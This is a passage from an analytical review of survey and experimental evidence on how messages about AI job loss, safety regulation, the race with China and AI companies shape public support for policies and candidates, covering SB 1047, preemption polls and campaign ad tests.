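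About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, the margin of error on a difference would be about 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

### Why demand for action did not become demand for particular policies

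People then ticked every policy they favoured from a list of nine. The table shows how each speech changed support, in percentage points. For these figures, Battiston and colleagues excluded the 5% of respondents who admitted to not paying attention, which made little difference to the results.

| Policy | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
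| Redistribution | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Constraints on big tech companies | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| A tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |

Support for redistribution rose by nearly the same amount whichever speech people read, so the politician's view of AI is unlikely to be the reason. Any speech on the subject may make people think that the government should act. The groups may also have become less alike, because only people assigned to a speech faced the quiz, and some gave up there, especially younger, poorer and less educated people. Those who stayed may have been more willing to work through a list of nine policies. Battiston and colleagues could not correct for this difference in patience, but they reweighted the answers for age, education, income and other characteristics and got slightly stronger results.

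The results in the last two rows fit the speeches better. A robot tax would slow automation and tax credits would speed it up, and support for each changed roughly as one would expect from the speeches. Support for the robot tax differed by about 4 points between the pessimistic and optimistic speech groups, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers without naming a policy, and a general question about intervention lets people imagine whichever policy they like. Someone could agree while imagining a ban on replacing people with AI, which was not on the list. "Redistribution" combined a minimum wage, a universal income, unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour, and most people had opinions on those long before they had any on AI.

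The results provide very little evidence about support for safety rules. The only item on AI regulation also covered social media, and its stated purpose was to protect privacy, limit face recognition and stop information from being spread without consent. Nothing on the list would have required safety tests or limited what companies build.

### Does "politicizing AI" make people less willing to act?

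Battiston and colleagues subtitled their study "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", a claim they base on three petitions they posted on Change.org, one for each speech. Respondents could promise to sign one of them or decline. In the control group, 45% promised to sign: 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The next table shows how the speeches changed these figures, in percentage points.

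| Speech | Any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The subtitle is true of two of the three speeches, the optimistic and balanced ones, which made people less willing to sign any petition. The study's introduction correctly attributes the fall of about 3 points to these "non-pessimistic" speeches. None of the pessimistic speech's effects was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard error gives a plausible range for its effect on signing any petition, from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.3. This evidence therefore gives campaigners little reason to fear that warning people about job loss will discourage them from acting.

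"Reduces mobilization" is a slightly odd description even of the other two speeches. The optimistic speech mostly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech mostly reduced support for the optimistic one. People who have just heard that AI will create jobs have less reason to demand protection from it, but it is surprising that they did not move to the optimistic petition instead.

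The quiz also complicates the comparison, because the control group didn't have to take it. Suppose that reading any speech and answering questions about it made people 3 points less willing to do another task. The pessimistic speech would then have raised willingness by nearly 4 points, enough to offset the drop. We could tell whether this happened if the control group had read a speech on an unrelated topic, such as road repairs, and taken a quiz on it.

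The falls were also concentrated in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness by 5.1 points. The speeches lowered it by 1.4 to 3.0 points in Germany and Italy, where neither fall was significant by itself.

Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic speech seemed to mobilise some groups. It raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people outside work, education and training. But they looked at 12 groups, so one or two such results could be luck. The second group is also so large that it must include many pensioners, so the two results partly describe the same people.

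I would also question the word "politicizing". The politician was invented, belonged to no party and had no opponent, and 84% of respondents said the survey didn't feel politically slanted. Politicization usually means that parties take opposite sides and their supporters follow. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two other researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI and work already divide along party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that politicians could easily exploit this division. That doesn't contradict the petition results, because the experiment didn't test a speech with a party label.

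### From 43% to 3%

Across all four groups, almost 43% of people promised to sign a petition. Only 320 people, about 3%, signed one, so roughly one in 15 kept the promise.

Some of this gap is due to inconvenience. The polling company did not allow a link next to the question, so people had to answer several more pages and then leave the survey for another website. The survey was also anonymous, whereas signing a petition means giving a name. Other people probably never meant to sign, and said yes because it was easy and seemed helpful. The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed, but a campaign's supporters face the same inconvenience and temptation to promise too much.

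Similar numbers of people had promised to sign the balanced and pessimistic petitions, but the balanced one received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. By a rough calculation, 9% of those who promised to sign the balanced petition did so, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced text with less anger and fear than the others. Perhaps people prefer to sign something moderate, even if they are happy to endorse something stronger in private.

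Some other tests, such as the British trial in which extinction came last, measure only stated willingness. If petitions can rank differently by promises than by signatures, the messages in those tests may also rank differently when measured by action.

Nobody knows whether any of the speeches changed the number of signatures, because Battiston and colleagues could not match names on Change.org to groups in the survey. They did record who clicked on the link, but used this data only to estimate polarization. Even if they had matched the names, with about 80 signatures per group, a speech would have had to raise or lower signing by nearly a third for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

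Battiston and colleagues calculate that if the whole United States population signed at the same rate, there would be 6.8 million signatures. I would not plan a campaign around that number, because it is based on every adult taking a 15-minute paid survey about AI and then receiving a link.

### Telling workers about their own jobs

The results from the speeches suggest that messages about job loss raise worry and demand for action more readily than support for redistribution. But the speeches were about workers in general, and people may want redistribution more when they learn that they might need it themselves.

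*The Impact of Fear of Automation* provides the best evidence for this. In its experiment, American workers learned the probability of job loss in their own occupation. This changed how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted, and made them more likely to say they would join a union. The effects came mostly from people who learned their risk was higher than they had thought. That may be why a general warning has less effect. Most people already expect AI to destroy jobs, but far fewer know how likely they are to lose their own.

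Despite what people in Trippenbach's focus groups said about retraining, the information did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Instead, they became more likely to say they would take collective action.

Other experiments fit the pattern better. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and others (2025), in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. This threat was also personal, so a personal threat is not always enough to raise support for redistribution. Perhaps a probability of job loss makes people think about insurance, while a video makes them think about stopping automation, but this is a guess, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

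*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) summarises two earlier sets of experiments. In Spain, information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing it down, but not for compensating the people it harmed. In a series of American studies, Baobao Zhang gave people information about automation, in some cases about their own job. The information changed their beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. Zhang had also expected that people who learned how many jobs automation threatens might blame immigration and trade less, but none of her three studies found this, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

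Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect work, which reduced their concern. The findings shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand, so an average effect near zero could hide real changes. The paper first appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and an accurate summary of the evidence might be less reassuring today.

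### What happened when people used AI themselves

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom to do three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They randomly assigned 504 of them to a group encouraged to use ChatGPT and told the rest to work without it, but gave neither group a message.

People who used ChatGPT for office work did not think they were any more likely to lose their jobs to technology, or to someone better at using it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

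They nevertheless became more supportive of social policy, most clearly of government-provided training, though the evidence was weaker for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left. This pattern, with less support for restricting AI and more for helping workers, is almost the reverse of the one in the other experiments.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others who would not. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account when most people had never used the technology, so they had better reason than most to think they were ahead. Nervous beginners might react differently. Half an hour of useful help from a chatbot reduced both fear of AI and demand for limits on it, which is an awkward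 finding for campaigners. Many more people have had that experience since 2023.

### Lower prices and other causes of job loss

Most warnings about job loss leave out the benefits of automation. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) compared people who read about both the costs and the benefits with people who read about the costs alone, in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. People's policy preferences were "relatively fixed", and mentioning the benefits made little difference to them. Because the comparison group also read about the costs, the experiment does not show how a warning compares with no message.

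A later experiment made people weigh jobs against prices. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians about generative AI and offshoring (moving work abroad). They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to see how much each one matters. People cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment. A job-loss message could therefore become less persuasive once an opponent points out that AI makes things cheaper. However, the experiment measured views of scenarios and did not test a job-loss message against that reply.

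People also preferred AI to offshoring, and other studies suggest that voters react less strongly when machines cause job loss. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, in which automation and AI raised support for candidates who promised to protect workers less than offshoring did. Education News Canada's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes a study of 3,500 people in the United States, which found that they are more likely to turn to authoritarian leaders in response to offshoring than to automation. One reason may be that people can blame someone when a factory moves abroad, while automation can look like progress that nobody chose.

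### How far the pattern holds

The pattern holds fairly well for warnings about workers in general. The Spanish experiment and the robot tax results both suggest that people who hear that technology threatens jobs want to slow it down more than they want to compensate those who lose out. In the survey by Borwein and colleagues, people who saw AI as a threat also preferred policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt. But that survey tested no message, so it can't show that making people see AI as a threat would change their preferences.

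The pattern is much less reliable when people learn about their own risk. Information about their occupation changed what American workers wanted from taxes and handouts, while the videos did not affect support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues found that people responded on behalf of workers in general. They contrast this with the video experiment and a 2025 study of voters in 15 European democracies, and read both as evidence that people respond to threats to their own job.

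Policies that slow automation do not necessarily slow AI development, so the general pattern may help a campaign for limits on AI less than it seems to. A robot tax, for example, would make it more expensive to replace a warehouse worker, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

None of these experiments compared a message about job loss with one about catastrophe. Battiston's 6.7-point effect is hard to compare with the smaller effects on support for regulation in the experiments on environmental and everyday risks, because those experiments used rating scales and asked about particular kinds of regulation. Battiston and colleagues asked only whether policymakers should intervene, which is easier to agree with, and an extinction warning might have just as large an effect on that question.

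## Tests that show people both sides

In most of the experiments on catastrophe and job loss, people read one side's message and answered questions without seeing the opposing arguments. A voter who hears that AI needs strict rules will probably also hear that the rules would eliminate jobs, help China or give bureaucrats too much power. A test that leaves out these replies tends to overstate how much support a campaign would end up with.

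### How competitive framing experiments work

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman developed experiments on competitive framing, in which people hear rival ways of presenting the same issue. Researchers randomly assign people to hear one side alone, both sides together, or one side and then the other after a delay. Here are invented results for a law requiring safety tests:

| What people read | Support for the law |
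|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| A warning about AI | 68% |
| An objection to the law | 50% |
| Both together | 59% |
| The warning, then the objection two weeks later | 53% |

The warning alone raises support by 8 points, but the objection cancels that gain when people read both together, so a campaigner who tested only the warning would expect too much from it. In the last row, support is only 3 points higher than among people who read the objection alone, so the warning's effect had mostly worn off by the time people read the objection. If support in that row had been 66%, the warning would have given people an opinion that could withstand an objection.

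In experiments published in 2007, Chong and Druckman found that the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. In experiments published in 2010, they separated the two sides by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the side they had heard last, but those who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

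Most of the two-sided evidence on AI comes from polls in which every respondent saw both arguments. These polls measure opinion after a short debate, but not how much either argument changed it.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to follow safety protocols and undergo audits. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Before the veto, supporters and opponents both published polls and claimed that the public agreed with them.

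Supporters of SB 1047 reported large majorities in favour of it. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, published *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which also cites an earlier poll in which 77% of Californians were in favour. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, found 59% for and 20% against in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, and 65% for and 25% against in a later survey, *Poll*.

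The polling firm Bold Decision got the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The memo names no sponsor. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by a supporter of the bill, accuses opponents of releasing a biased poll, apparently this one.

AIPI then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers 1,018 likely voters gave on 13 and 14 September.

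| Poll | The case against | The case for | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, August | Fines for startups that "don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" | None | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | It "could cause centralization of power within the AI industry" | AI "may be used for dangerous purposes", such as cyberattacks | 62% | 25% |

Support for the bill differed by 34 points between two polls taken a month apart. Part of the gap arose because Bold Decision offered a neutral option, which 26% chose. But among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in Bold Decision's poll and 71% in the joint one.

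Bold Decision's question was one-sided and misleading about the bill. The main rules applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford. The previous question included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The poll is good evidence that opponents could turn people against a bill they knew little about if nobody answered their arguments.

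The joint poll is a fairer guide to opinion after a debate, and it suggests that the misuse argument remained persuasive when people also saw the objection about concentrated power. But AIPI's printed version of the question ends with the supporters' case, which may have given them an advantage. The objection about open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) may also have meant little to people outside the industry.

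Support looked weaker in the poll's later questions. When people chose between longer lists of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the arguments came with the names of people and organisations on each side, and critics warned of lost innovation, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead was then 15 points, down from 37 earlier in the poll.

Naming supporters and critics probably caused some of this fall. Among Democrats, agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% between the last two questions, while among Republicans it hardly changed. The named critics included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. That gave Democrats a reason to reconsider the bill, whatever they thought of AI. But the names were not assigned at random, and the arguments changed too.

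### Federal preemption of state laws

In 2025, Congress began arguing over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws on AI. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that May, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual military spending bill. Both sides again had polls showing that voters agreed with them.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). TechNet, a technology industry group that wanted one national policy, published *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed preemption, asked about the spending bill in its *Poll*.

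| Poll | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% agreed |
| TechNet, June 2025 | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or 50 state policies | 71% chose the national policy |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | A provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% supported it, 57% opposed it |

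When Common Sense Media asked more directly about the ten-year ban, 59% of respondents opposed it. TechNet repeated its survey in the same month as the Institute for Family Studies' poll. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans (75%) Want a Single National AI Development* (2025) reports that three-quarters of respondents wanted a national policy.

These results are compatible because someone can want national rules and still object to blocking state laws, especially if Congress has passed nothing to replace them. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer TechNet's question did not allow.

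The SB 1047 polls show the same problem. When Bold Decision asked whether the federal government or the states would best handle AI policy, 51% said the federal government and 25% said the states. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. The possibility that Congress would do nothing seems to matter a great deal to people, and pollsters can leave it out without stating anything false.

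TechNet's survey is also a before-and-after test. TechNet asked respondents about a national policy, presented a series of statements about the problems with state laws, including that they would make it harder to beat China, and then asked again. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%, or by 4.3 points before rounding. The opposing case was a single sentence, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead the way. These nearly one-sided arguments won over about one in seven of those who had preferred state policies. The effect of the arguments may have been even smaller, because the survey had no control group and the second question included a reminder that people sometimes change their minds.

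Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, included both sides' arguments in a question about the military spending bill. It attributed them to Republicans and Democrats, so people could answer out of party loyalty without weighing either argument. Opinion on the issue clearly differed by party. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, Harris voters opposed preemption by 70% to 14%, and Trump voters by only 43% to 25%.

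Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports surveys in the districts of two members of Congress behind a new preemption bill, and says wide majorities opposed it. The title suggests that the surveys' sponsor had already decided the bill would weaken AI laws.

### A longer debate about safety tests

The most thorough two-sided test comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Its researchers brief people on a proposal, show them arguments for and against it, and then ask whether they favour it. Experts from each side review the text in advance. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire, which 1,202 adults answered in July and August 2025.

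One proposal would require AI systems to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. People read five arguments for it and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was.

| Argument against testing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and insert their own bias | 69% |
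| The private sector can act faster than the government | 64% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Caution would hurt innovation, and consumers would pay the costs | 60% |
| Companies will fix problems themselves to keep their customers | 59% |

Distrust of government was the strongest objection, ahead of the one about innovation and cost. All five arguments in favour scored higher, at 77% to 84%. After reading all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

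Most people found every objection convincing and still supported the tests. At least four in ten must have found both the first argument and the reply to it convincing. An objection can therefore seem reasonable to most people without changing their answer, perhaps because they think the tests are worth the drawback. Republicans found the point about bureaucrats slightly more convincing than Democrats did, yet 84% of them favoured the tests, compared with 81% of Democrats.

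The researchers did not assign the arguments at random, but a later survey provides a rough comparison. In February 2026, the same centre asked a national sample about similar proposals without presenting any arguments (Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the earlier results.

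| Proposal | Support after arguments, 2025 | Support without arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits | 78% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign adverts | 80% | 82% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 74% | 79% |

On average, support was less than 2 points lower when people had read both sides. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation, but the surveys took place six months apart and described the proposals differently. The sample of proposals is also biased. The Program for Public Consultation chose the 2026 questions because the policies had won bipartisan support in its earlier surveys (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026), so a policy that had lost its majority after people read the arguments would not be in the table.

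All five proposals also deal with particular uses of AI. None would stop a company from building a more powerful model, so the results are weak evidence of how support for that kind of limit would change after people saw both sides.

The objection that regulation harms innovation is much less persuasive when people have to choose between innovation and something else they value. In Common Sense Media's poll, 86% preferred an approach that protects children online, and 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth. Few people would choose growth over protecting children, so a skilled opponent would not present that choice. Opponents of SB 1047, for example, talked about startups and jobs.

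### The claim that the danger is science fiction

Few surveys have tested this objection by itself. In July 2024, AIPI (2024) asked Californians to choose between arguments about SB 1047, and the opponents' case accused supporters of "fear mongering". But it also said that the bill would harm innovation and create red tape, so the results don't show the effect of the accusation alone. The joint poll with Ball included a milder version, that laws should focus on current harms, but it also combined this with other objections.

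The objection might work, since most people lowered their estimate of the danger in AI Impacts' first poll, which paired each argument with counterarguments. But that poll measured belief in a catastrophe, while the Maryland results measure support for rules. Someone who decides that extinction is far-fetched can still want safety tests because of biased loan decisions. The objection could therefore hurt a campaign that justifies a law only by the risk of extinction more than one that gives several reasons.

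### The race objection

The race objection, that regulation would let China get ahead, appeals to a common worry. In TechNet's June survey, 70% of respondents were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and 67% were concerned that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to beat them.

However, most people put safety first when pollsters make them choose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% favoured safe development and 23% favoured staying ahead. A majority that large suggests that many people who worry about China would still accept a slower pace. But opponents would present a harder choice by arguing that falling behind China is itself dangerous, a claim the question leaves out.

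The Maryland survey came closer to a real debate. One argument against a treaty banning autonomous weapons was that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Between 60% and 64% of people found each argument against the treaty convincing, but 74% favoured it in the end. Support was 5 points lower than in the 2026 survey without arguments and 7 points lower than in the centre's 2024 survey. The argument about enemies gaining an advantage may have caused some of the 5-point gap. It is less likely to explain the fall since 2024, unless it had become more persuasive, because the centre presented both sides in both years.

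America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, reports that the threat of China leading in AI "can soften support for restrictions". It also found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid development, with little difference between the parties. Measuring the effect of the China threat properly would require telling a randomly chosen group about it and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't told.

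The 2018 experiment by the Center for the Governance of AI randomly assigned some participants to read an article urging the United States to stay ahead in AI, which had little effect. But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and the researchers did not test support for domestic safety rules. No published experiment seems to have measured how much support for an AI safety law drops when people hear that it could make the United States fall behind, even though politicians often make this argument.

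People can also want the United States to lead in AI without fearing China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND suggests that many of them mainly want the benefits of the technology. If so, an opponent might persuade more people by talking about lost cures and industries than by talking about China. People who want the United States to lead can still want rules. Gallup found that Americans favour progress in AI but still prioritise rules on safety and data security.

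### The racing argument

In the racing argument, the same competition is a reason for rules or a treaty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a version of this argument about countries, saying that talk of an arms race weakens efforts to coordinate internationally. It cites scholars who see the same thinking behind China's lenient rules. If each government avoids regulation because it expects the other to avoid it too, both end up with less safety than they might have wanted.

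In the Maryland survey, 84% of people found the argument convincing when it was applied to companies, as many as for any other argument in the debate about testing. This version claimed that corporations "cut corners on safety testing" to beat their competitors. But the passage also called companies reckless in their pursuit of profit and compared AI to social media, so anger at technology companies may have contributed as much as the point about competition.

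The version about countries has less support. In the Maryland centre's 2026 survey, 77% favoured working towards an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, but the question did not mention a race or the option of acting alone. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, they were almost evenly divided. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. Support for a treaty seems to fall when people have to choose between it and national independence.

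None of these polls compared the argument that competition with China calls for regulation with the argument that it rules regulation out. An experiment could give two groups the same paragraph about that competition, followed by different conclusions. One group would read that the two countries need a treaty, and the other that new rules would make the United States fall behind. A third group would read both conclusions, and a control group would read neither. This would show whether mentioning the race strengthens the case for regulation or mainly reminds people of the case against it.

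### Is support for regulation firmer than support for a pause?

Surveys often find broad approval of AI regulation, but researchers have rarely tested that approval against opposing arguments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found substantial agreement in all seven countries it surveyed that AI "requires regulation". That statement names no agency, cost or penalty, so opponents have little to attack, and someone who agrees with it can still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

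The evidence that the public supports safety tests is stronger, because people still supported the tests after reading five objections. Support for SB 1047 was much less stable, even though the bill was also about safety. Most voters probably had no opinion of the bill itself and judged it by the description they read. Opponents can therefore gain more by describing a law as something other than a safety test than by arguing against safety tests.

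Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 73% supported strong regulation and a smaller majority, 64%, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. The survey asked about the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but asking about benefits doesn't tell people why a pause might fail. Polls have found less support for a pause when the wording was more neutral or the options included slowing down. The race objection applies more strongly to a pause than to safety tests, since a pause would stop American companies while Chinese ones might continue. No published test seems to have measured how much of the 64% would remain after people heard this objection.

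## Pollsters' tests for campaigns, and messages that blame AI companies

Campaign pollsters want to know whether a message wins votes, not whether it makes people more worried about AI. In March 2026, the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research reported how much seven messages about AI raised support for a candidate. The best raised it by 1.9 percentage points, while two attacks on large technology companies over data centers raised it by 0.6 points each. Polls about distrust of AI companies and their political spending produce much larger numbers, but they measure how many people agree rather than how many changed their minds.

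### How a campaign ad test works

The pollster recruits people from web panels, randomly assigns them to see an ad or no ad, and asks everyone which candidate or policy they support. The ad's score is the difference in support between the two groups, in percentage points. As in other web-panel surveys, the people who join may not represent the public.

Firms often test many messages at once. For *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people to see how well each one moved voters towards a Democratic candidate. If each person had seen one message or none, each group would have had about 250 people, and a simple comparison with the control group would have had a margin of error of nearly 9 points, far too large for measuring effects of 1 or 2 points.

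Pollsters can get much more precise results by showing each person several messages, or by asking people beforehand how they would vote and adjusting for the answer. It is hard to tell how precise Blue Rose's results are. The firm does not share its methodology, according to a press report quoted in Eschaton's blog post *The Message Factory* (2025).

Blue Rose also gives messages a percentile rank among those it has tested. The rank makes it easy to compare a message about AI with one about gas prices, but it can make small differences look large.

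### Seven messages about AI

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) has the clearest published scores for these messages, which the firm tested for Democratic candidates for governor. The firm produced the research for America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns on climate change.

| Message | Effect on support (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 | 95th |
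| Protect families from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Protect artists and writers from having their work copied | +1.3 | 69th |
| Make AI companies protect children | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech billionaires" over data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Stand up to Big Tech over data centers that raise local costs | +0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

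The gap between the 20th and 95th percentiles is 1.5 points. Blue Rose gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these tests, so some of the ranking may be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison would need about 11,000 people per group to distinguish the message about human decisions from the one about billionaires. It would need about 2,200 per group if people's voting intentions beforehand had a correlation of 0.9 with their later answers.

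Blue Rose concludes that messages about "abstract concepts like fairness and corruption" work less well than messages about protecting people. But several of the higher-scoring messages also blame companies. The top one includes a promise to "stop corporations from hiding behind algorithms", and the one about artists is against exploiting human expression for corporate profit. Both messages that scored 0.6 were about data centers and said less about what the candidate would do, which may explain their low scores better than the blame does.

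No message on the list warned of a catastrophe. The one about human decisions comes closest to the loss-of-control argument, but it concerns a machine rejecting a job application rather than acting against humanity. The scores are also of limited use to a safety campaign, because a message might win votes for a Democrat without making anyone more supportive of safety tests. Voters may simply like a candidate who promises to protect their children.

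### The survey of March 2026

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* combines several opinion surveys with a separate set of ad tests. On 11 March 2026, 6,594 people answered questions about AI and work. Blue Rose does not report any ad effects from that survey.

Most respondents were worried about jobs, with 79% concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear. Fewer (56%) were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, and only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. Job loss for any reason includes job loss caused by AI, so it should worry at least as many people. Naming AI probably made the danger easier to imagine, which suggests that some of the concern in such surveys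 comes from the wording.

Respondents also favoured making companies pay:

- By 58% to 20%, they put helping workers who lose their jobs to AI ahead of giving technology companies incentives to keep innovating.
- By 55% to 24%, they thought companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, rather than profit as much as the market allows.
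- Asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose a tax on people with more than $50 million.

The last result suggests that blaming companies may appeal to voters of both parties more than blaming the rich does. Trump voters preferred the company tax to a tax on the rich by 50% to 20%, and Harris voters preferred it by 47% to 33%. However, the question was about repairing damage done by AI, which made a tax on AI companies the more obvious answer.

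The ad results come from experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos between January 2025 and March 2026. Blue Rose combined the results and concluded that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its chart has a dot for each video, but the firm prints only one script and gives no score for it.

That script is about jobs and companies. It begins with the claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and that "mega-corporations" want to fire everyone and keep the profits. Next comes a promise of a new job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protection from losing their home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The script does not mention superintelligence, extinction or AI escaping control, and Blue Rose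 identifies no other video that does. The one result about AI smarter than humans came from an opinion question in a January survey of 8,559 people, in which 69% expected such AI to be mostly harmful.

Random assignment can show that a video raised support compared with no video. It is harder to show that the videos about AI did better than others because of their topic. They may have been better made, more novel to viewers, or made larger promises. A guarantee of free health care, for example, could win votes whatever came before it in the video.

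Older evidence suggests that no one topic reliably produces the best ads. Smith (2023), in *New study shoots down popular Democratic theories*, describes an analysis of 617 Democratic ads from 2018 and 2020. The testing company Swayable had shown the ads to 500,000 survey respondents in 146 experiments. Some ads did much better than others, but an ad's issue did not reliably predict how well it did. Swayable sells ad tests, so it benefits if campaigns believe that nobody can predict a good ad without testing. The ads also predate AI as an election issue. Still, one successful group of videos is weak evidence that the next populist ad about AI will do well.

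### The dispute over the survey

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation and receives funding from technology companies. In *Polling as Propaganda*, ITIF calls Blue Rose's work "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat" and accuses the firm of choosing alarming headlines, asking leading questions and testing a false claim. Blue Rose does not appear to have published a reply.

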